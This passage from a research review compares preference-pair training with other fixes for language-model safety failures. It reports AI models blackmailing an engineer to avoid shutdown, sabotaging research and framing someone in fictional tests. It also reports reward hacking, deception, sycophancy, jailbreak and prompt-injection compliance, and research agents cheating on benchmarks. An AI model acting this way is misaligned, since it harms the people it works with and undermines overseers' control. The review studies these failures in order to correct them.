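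Next, Lee and colleagues kept the 3-billion-parameter model as the source of rejected solutions and used increasingly capable models for the chosen ones. A judge model rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including whether each step followed from the last. On that quality, the gap between chosen and rejected solutions grew from 0.96 with the 7-billion-parameter s1 to 2.08 with a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron. As the gap widened, the trained model's scores barely changed in mathematics but rose steadily in science and code. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model was already too good at mathematics to improve much.

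Because the rejected solutions always came from the same model, a wider gap also meant that the chosen solutions were better. The 49-billion-parameter model was far stronger on science and code than the model being trained, scoring 77.0 per cent against 57.7 on a broad test of expert knowledge (MMLU-Pro). The gains on new subjects may therefore have come from the quality of the chosen solutions as much as from the gap. Geng and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses beyond the student's level added little, but their result was an average over many benchmarks.

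Lee and colleagues tested whether the gap was mainly about getting the right answer. They had a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model write all the solutions to 3,500 problems, then built four sets of pairs, one for each combination of correct and incorrect answers.

| Chosen solution | Rejected solution | Science score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09% |
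| Correct | Correct | 56.72% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63% |

The best and worst science scores differ by only 0.63 points. In mathematics, all four sets raised the score from its starting point of about 71.1 per cent. The results ranged from 71.9 per cent for pairs of two incorrect solutions to 73.0 per cent for pairs that preferred a correct solution over an incorrect one. With differences this small, another training run might rank the sets differently.

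Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the answer. However, mathematics scores also improved after training on pairs in which the incorrect solution was marked as preferred over the correct one. Reasoning quality could explain that improvement only if the incorrect solutions were better reasoned, which seems unlikely. Some of the gain may come from an effect of DPO training that does not depend on which solution is better. Training on the same pairs with random labels would measure that effect.

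Selecting pairs by their gaps worked better than this experiment might suggest. The researchers started with 16,500 pairs and picked those with the largest gap on each of the five qualities. About 5,000 of these gave results close to those of the full set, and on hard mathematics they scored within 0.65 points of the full set's 60 per cent. Selecting for coherence between steps worked most consistently. But 87 per cent of the top 1,000 pairs on that measure were also in the top 1,000 for sensible overall strategy, so the two qualities are hard to tell apart.

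### Whether the two arguments conflict

The amount of text that differs and the gap in quality are separate properties of a pair. Correcting one sign in a long calculation changes a single character but can turn a wrong answer into a right one, while two essays that share almost no sentences can be equally good. Geng and colleagues suggest light human edits and deliberate corruptions of existing text as ways to create a delta.

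The studies also measure different things. The CLAIR study and Geng and colleagues tested general ability on benchmarks, while CH-Wang and colleagues measured which answers people preferred on questions like those in training. Only Lee and colleagues deliberately trained on one subject and tested on others. None of the four corrected a specific fault, such as sycophancy, and then checked whether the correction held when a correlation in the training data no longer did, or whether it spread to prompts where it did not belong. When the fault is known, the developer can say what should differ between the two answers, so a varied set of small edits seems more sensible. When the goal is to improve reasoning in general, nobody can list everything that makes one solution better than another, but pairing solutions from a stronger and a weaker writer supplies those differences.

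The two sides disagree about whether irrelevant differences matter much when the quality gap is large. The Stronger Preferred pairs had a large gap and did harm under every contrastive loss, whereas Lee and colleagues' pairs with the largest gaps did well. The source of the rejected responses may be one reason. In Stronger Preferred, the model being trained wrote them, so everything distinctive about its style was on the rejected side, including harmless or useful habits. In Lee and colleagues' pairs, a weaker model wrote them. The tasks, losses and lengths of training also differed, so this explanation needs a separate test. Karouzos and colleagues' machine-made pairs don't help settle the question, because nearly all of the benefit came from imitating the teacher's answers.

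A direct comparison would vary edit size and quality gap independently. It could keep the chosen responses fixed and change only the rejected ones, using a judge's scores to match the quality gap across edit sizes.

| Rejected response | Small quality gap | Large quality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Edited copy of the chosen response | One minor error added | Several serious errors added |
| Independent answer by another model | Slightly worse answer | Much worse answer |

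If irrelevant differences are the main danger, edited copies should do better than independent answers whether the quality gap is small or large, especially on tests that reverse a correlation found in the independent answers, such as one between length and quality. If the quality gap matters most, pairs with a large gap should do better for both edited copies and independent answers, including on new subjects. Some test prompts should be cases where the correction does not apply, since a larger gap could make the model overcorrect. Models would need to be trained on each set of pairs with both DPO and APO-zero, because a poor result for edited copies under DPO alone could be due to likelihood displacement.

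## Safety failures: contrastive training compared with other corrections

A developer who finds a safety failure can correct it with preference pairs, but SFT on good answers may be enough. Another option is to train the model to answer a manipulative prompt as it would answer a plain one. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents choose among such corrections for ten failures. The agents relied on contrastive training for some failures and hardly used it for others. Their choices are some evidence of when contrastive training helps, but smaller studies that compare the methods directly provide better evidence.

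### Ten failures, each with a hidden test

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, and trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about half an hour on one GPU. It then saw the model's scores on three to five public benchmarks and tried to improve on them. A further benchmark stayed hidden from the agents.

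| Failure | What the model does wrong | Benchmarks the agents optimised | Hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | Factual questions, requests for feedback, personal disputes | False assumptions that the user presses over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Three kinds of disguise | A new kind of disguise and a different grader |
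| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | Hidden instructions in text, attacks from an online game | Hidden instructions in the output of software tools |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Text-adventure games, a test of instrumental goals | Other games from the same collection |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | Three parts of MASK, an honesty test | New incentives to deceive |
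| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Answering from documents and checking claims against them | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Reference letters and professional biographies | Scenes with two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Three tests of when sharing is appropriate | Cases under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
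| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | Tasks where the model can see or influence its own score | Games where reward conflicts with ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Tests of calibration and of declining to answer | Science questions |

The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark examples, and a monitoring model checked their code to enforce this. The gains therefore can't come from imitating a better writer, whereas most of the gains on the machine-made news summaries of Karouzos and colleagues did. A later check found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 proposed methods, but in none of those reported as winners. In most of the 39 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance.

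Each hidden benchmark had to test the same kind of failure with different material. For deception, this ruled out tests where someone instructs the model to lie, because a model that lies under pressure may do so for other reasons. Some hidden benchmarks differ more than others from the ones the agents optimised. For prompt injection, the material changes from ordinary text to software tools, whereas for power seeking it only changes to other games in the same collection. The hidden test for power seeking is therefore one of the milder ones, and power seeking is where the agents relied most on preference pairs.

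### The closed fraction and the geometric mean

A gain of ten points means more on a benchmark where the model already scores 85 than on one where it scores 20. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score a method closes:

$$\mathrm{closed}(b) = \frac{s_b - s_b^{0}}{1 - s_b^{0}}$$

Here $s_b^{0}$ is the model's score on benchmark $b$ before training, $s_b$ is its score after training, and 1 is the best possible score. A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 closes 0.30 of a 0.60 gap, so its closed fraction is 0.5. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 also gives 0.5. A model that drops from 0.40 to 0.34 gets −0.1.

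The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the closed fractions, which is the cube root of their product when there are three benchmarks. The three methods in the table have the same ordinary average.

| Closed fractions on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

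The score is a product, so it is zero if any factor is zero. Chen and colleagues also give a score of zero if any benchmark gets worse. An agent therefore can't score well by mastering one benchmark and ignoring the others.

The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. This check was loose, because a method failed only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods lowered the score on IFEval, the test of instruction following, and five lowered it by 9.5 to 12 points. Some of the safety gains may therefore have come with a fair loss of usefulness.

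### Hidden benchmarks, audits and larger models

For all ten failures, the method with the best overall score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This is good evidence that the agents had found more than tricks for particular benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose one of the leading methods for each failure, so the benchmark was no longer a fully independent test of the chosen method. They therefore tested the chosen methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents a scenario and plays the user, trying to draw out the failure over one, three or five turns. A judge model rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every combination of failure and number of turns.

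The audits for deception and prompt injection also included lower-ranked methods. The table gives average ratings for three-turn conversations and covers only methods that passed the capability check and had an overall score above zero.

| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Trained with a method at the very bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Trained with a method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
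| Trained with a method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Trained with the reported method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Prompt injection became much rarer or milder, but a model with an average rating of 5.7 for deception still often deceives. The bottom row is hardly better than the one above it, so the last part of the agents' search raised benchmark scores without making the models much safer in conversation. The weakest deception method improved every benchmark a little but made the audit rating worse.

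Benchmark scores and audit results were also weakly linked in extra runs on power seeking and sycophancy, where agents could train only with methods that a judge model rated as surprising. For power seeking, the resulting method matched the winner from the ordinary runs on the benchmarks and was far safer in the audits. For sycophancy, it beat the ordinary winner on the benchmarks but was barely safer than the untrained model in the audits.

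In this study, transfer to larger models means repeating each chosen method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues did this, the gains on the hidden benchmarks held up. This shows that the methods also work on a larger model, which would matter to a developer who tests on a small model before a large training run. The experiment doesn't test whether a learned correction carries over to new inputs.

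Another experiment used a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 2,400 training examples for it, which raised its safety score in Petri audits to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But the agent had been optimising for those same audits, so they were not a held-out test. The agent also could not choose the training method, so the result doesn't show whether contrastive training was a good choice.

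### Optimising a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues showed the need for several benchmarks when they gave a team of agents only one. The team's method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on the prompt injection benchmark it optimised. On two benchmarks the team hadn't seen, the same method closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on the other.

The researchers repeated the test with jailbreaks on a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents each optimised for a different benchmark. A typical agent's best method closed between 24 and 79 per cent of the gap, depending on the benchmark. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three unseen benchmarks, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero. Refusing more requests of every kind could also easily raise the score on one benchmark, so the researchers had to run a separate check to rule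 this out.

All of these benchmarks measure the model's own behaviour on unseen examples, and the agents never saw the test questions, but the methods still fitted one style of attack. A developer who trains on one set of preference pairs and tests on held-out pairs from the same source has less reason than these agents had to expect the correction to transfer.

### Where the agents used preference pairs

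Across all runs, 56 per cent of the proposed methods mainly used SFT and 28 per cent used preference optimisation (DPO and similar methods). The agents' choice of method varied greatly between failures.

| Failure | What the agents proposed |
|---|---|
| Power seeking | 95 per cent used preference optimisation, mostly DPO |
| Sycophancy | 98 per cent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers |
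| Jailbreaks | Began with SFT and moved to preference optimisation about halfway |
| Concealing uncertainty | Began with SFT and moved to preference optimisation about halfway |

These shares are weak evidence about which method works best. Chen and colleagues attribute them largely to the published literature, which the agents had read before they started. Agents working on sycophancy built on a well-known earlier method that used synthetic examples, and they may have stuck with it because it was familiar. The scores for power seeking and sycophancy also can't be compared, because the models and benchmarks were different.

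The two switches are more informative. In both, the agents changed to preference optimisation after it had started to score better than SFT on the same model and benchmarks. But they were also refining their data and adding other techniques, so the change of loss may not explain the whole improvement.

A few proposals for reducing sycophancy did use contrastive training. In one, the model answers a question and a scripted user objects. Under separate instructions, the model then writes one reply that keeps its original answer and another that concedes. DPO trains on the first as the chosen response and the second as the rejected one.

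### Testing the objective and the data separately

Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with parts of the toolkit forbidden to find out whether the training objective or the data mattered more. In one version, the agents could add a KL term to SFT. The KL term trains the model to match all the next-word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, whereas ordinary SFT uses one written answer. The table shows what percentage of the gap the best method closed in each run.

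| What the agents could use | Overall | Feedback | Personal disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on public data | 6.0 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| SFT on any data | 4.5 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| SFT with a KL term, on any data | 18.7 | 61.9 | 12.9 |
| Any method | 26.4 | 67.7 | 33.3 |

Free choice of data made no meaningful difference to SFT's score, while one change to the objective quadrupled it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the choice of data. Each row reports only one run, so the small difference between the first two rows is not evidence of a real effect, but the increase in the third is large.

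The experiment shows that plain SFT was a poor choice for this failure, but not that contrastive training would have been better. Although DPO also changes the objective, the three restricted runs all prohibited preference optimisation, and the unrestricted agents almost never chose it. The comparison used only scores on the optimised benchmarks, so it's also unclear which of these methods would generalise best.

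The unrestricted winner may have used contrast in another way. It used a frozen copy of the model as a teacher, which the agents had improved by pushing its internal state away from a direction associated with sycophancy. Researchers usually find such a direction by comparing the model's states on good and bad responses. If the agents did so, the bad responses influenced the teacher even though they were never part of the loss.

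The table omits the third benchmark, on factual questions. The overall score implies that even the unrestricted winner closed less than a tenth of the gap on that benchmark. It became much better at giving candid feedback but only slightly better at telling users their facts were wrong.

### A contrast between prompts

The method that worked best against deception closed 82 per cent of the gap without training on rejected responses. It used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples, nearly all built from the model's own answers.

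Its main idea resembles the mirror pair about Sydney and Canberra. Two prompts ask the model to continue a passage truthfully, and they differ only in whether the passage contains a false statement, such as that Australia's capital is Sydney, or the true version. The training answer corrects the false statement before giving the model's own answer, but accepts the true one and carries on. Other examples show the model obeying harmless formatting instructions, so that it doesn't learn to ignore whatever someone adds to a prompt.

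This method contrasts two prompts that need different answers. It protects against overgeneralisation much as reverse pairs do, but its loss never directly trains the model to lower the probability of any response, so it avoids the main cause of likelihood displacement.

One of the human researchers in the study rejected DPO because of that risk, citing the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues. Chen and colleagues had asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, and this researcher's was the best human proposal for deception. It also trained the model on its own honest answers. The agents' methods scored higher than the human ones for all seven failures that people had worked on, but the agents could test and revise about 150 methods per failure, while each person had one attempt.

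### Consistency training with and without a rejected response

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) test contrast more directly in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They observe that a model often behaves well until someone adds something irrelevant to the prompt, such as the user's own opinion. Consistency training teaches the model to respond as if the addition weren't there.

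They call the prompt without the addition "clean" and the prompt with it "wrapped", and they compare three ways of training on the two.

| Method | What the model learns from |
|---|---|
| Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) | SFT on the wrapped prompt, with the model's answer to the clean prompt as the example |
| Activation consistency training (ACT) | The model's internal state on the clean prompt, which it learns to reproduce on the wrapped one |
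| DPO | The wrapped prompt, with the answer to the clean prompt as chosen and the answer to the wrapped prompt as rejected |

BCT and DPO both train the model towards the same good answer, but DPO also trains it away from the answer it currently gives. For sycophancy, the wrapped prompts were multiple-choice questions in which the user favoured a wrong option. The test used the same kind of prompt with questions from a different collection. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model did not choose the user's wrong option.

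| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 |

Of the three methods, DPO was the best on the smallest model and the worst on all the others. On Gemini, it raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 14 to 27 per cent.

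The results were quite different for jailbreaks. The next table gives the success rate of disguised harmful requests in ClearHarm, a public test set.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 | 2.1 | 16.9 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 | 33.7 | 72.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 | 3.5 |

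Here DPO matched or beat BCT on every model except two, where it did negligibly worse. But it tended to reduce helpfulness more. On one set of harmless requests that looked harmful, Gemini answered 98 per cent before training, 73 per cent after BCT and 64 per cent after DPO.

How the researchers selected the data may explain why DPO did so much better on jailbreaks. They kept only harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak prompt, so every pair contained a refusal and a harmful answer. They describe no such filter for the sycophancy pairs. Gemini already resisted the user's suggestion on 86 per cent of the test questions. If it did about as well on the training questions, most of its pairs contained two answers that picked the same option. DPO would then have made a good answer less likely and learned from incidental differences in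 wording. Razin and colleagues got a similar result from refusal training when most of their pairs contained two refusals.

The sycophancy scores fit this explanation. DPO improved the score by 23 points on the model that gave in most often and by 1 to 5 points on the three in the middle, but worsened it by 13 points on the model that gave in least. BCT also helped the better models less, because they had less room to improve, but it never made a model worse. Running DPO again with only the pairs where the two answers disagree would test the explanation directly.

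The sycophancy test has another weakness, which affects all three methods. The user always favoured a wrong option in both training and testing, so a model could do well by never picking the user's suggestion. Irpan and colleagues also checked accuracy on questions with no suggestion, but only prompts in which the user is right would reveal whether a model had learned to do this.

The source of the good answers also affects accuracy on ordinary questions. SFT on answers from GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, lowered Gemini's accuracy from 90.3 to 66.4 per cent. After BCT, which used Gemini's own answers, accuracy was 89.1 per cent.

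### When the model's own answers are the problem

Consistency training assumes that the model behaves well on clean prompts. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the model doesn't. They trained models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT.

The training data meant to produce sycophancy consisted of greatest common divisor problems in which the user offered an answer. In every example, the user was right and the model agreed. These examples correspond to the lower row of the Sydney and Canberra table, and none correspond to the upper row. The models learned to agree with wrong answers too, such as a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14, when it is 7.

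The table gives the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, over 20 runs for each entry.

| Misbehaviour | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, such as writing code that only passes the tests | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a spurious feature in restaurant reviews | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

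The same methods that reduced sycophancy for Irpan and colleagues increased it for Africa and Mani. They explain that the earlier models gave good answers to clean prompts, whereas their own models were already sycophantic and so supplied bad examples. This is plausible in general but hard to apply to some of their data, because one of the clean prompts only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

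They also suggest that consistency training strengthens stable habits and weakens brittle ones. Sycophantic agreement takes much the same form every time, while reward hacking depends on the details of the task. They found that two models of different sizes gave far more similar outputs in the sycophancy setting than in the reward hacking one. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models instead of one model under different prompts.

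The danger was greatest for models without earlier training on human preferences. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning, and lowered it by an average of 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions.

Africa and Mani didn't test DPO, but a preference pair built as Irpan and colleagues built theirs would have the same weakness, because a clean answer that shows the failure would become the chosen response. Using an outside judge doesn't guarantee safety either. In one comparison, a separate reward model picked the best of several answers for the model to learn from, and sycophancy still increased. This fits Sharma and colleagues' warning that reward models sometimes favour a sycophantic answer.

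### Declining to blackmail, with and without reasons

In fictional test scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models, working as autonomous agents, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of that training was RLHF on chat conversations without software tools. This contrastive feedback had been sufficient for chat, but it didn't carry over well to a model that could read email and act on what it found.

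In the experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 originally took an unethical option 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount | Rate of unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model declines | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model declines and reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
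| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | 1% |

The result in the second row is surprisingly weak. The model was trained on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining almost the same unethical option that it faced in the test, yet it still took that option in 15 per cent of cases. The researchers produced the better examples in the third row by adding instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for rules when they generated the responses, then removing those instructions before training. The new responses explained why the unethical option was wrong, while the earlier ones had often just passed over it.

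All of this training was SFT, with no contrast. The researchers discarded the transcripts in which the model misbehaved instead of using them as rejected responses, so the results don't show that reasons work better than contrast. They do show that the content of a good response can matter more than the fact that it is good, and this could be just as true of the chosen response in a preference pair. To test this, one could run DPO twice with the same unethical rejected responses, once with bare refusals as the chosen responses and once with reasoned ones.

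It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the reasons themselves, because the added instructions may have changed the responses in other ways, such as making the model more willing to defer to people.

Kutasov and colleagues tried using the RLHF reward model to pick the training transcripts, which worked even worse than having a language model check that the assistant declined. They believe the reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in this setting. If so, this is another case of a model trained on preferences failing on unfamiliar inputs.

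The most efficient training data was very unlike the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model has no tools to misuse and nothing to gain. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced the rate as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test. Quality was again crucial. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

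The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of automated safety tests than the models trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test. Anthropic's released models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 was not. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero and indistinguishable from Opus 4.5's, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often in situations very different from those scenarios.
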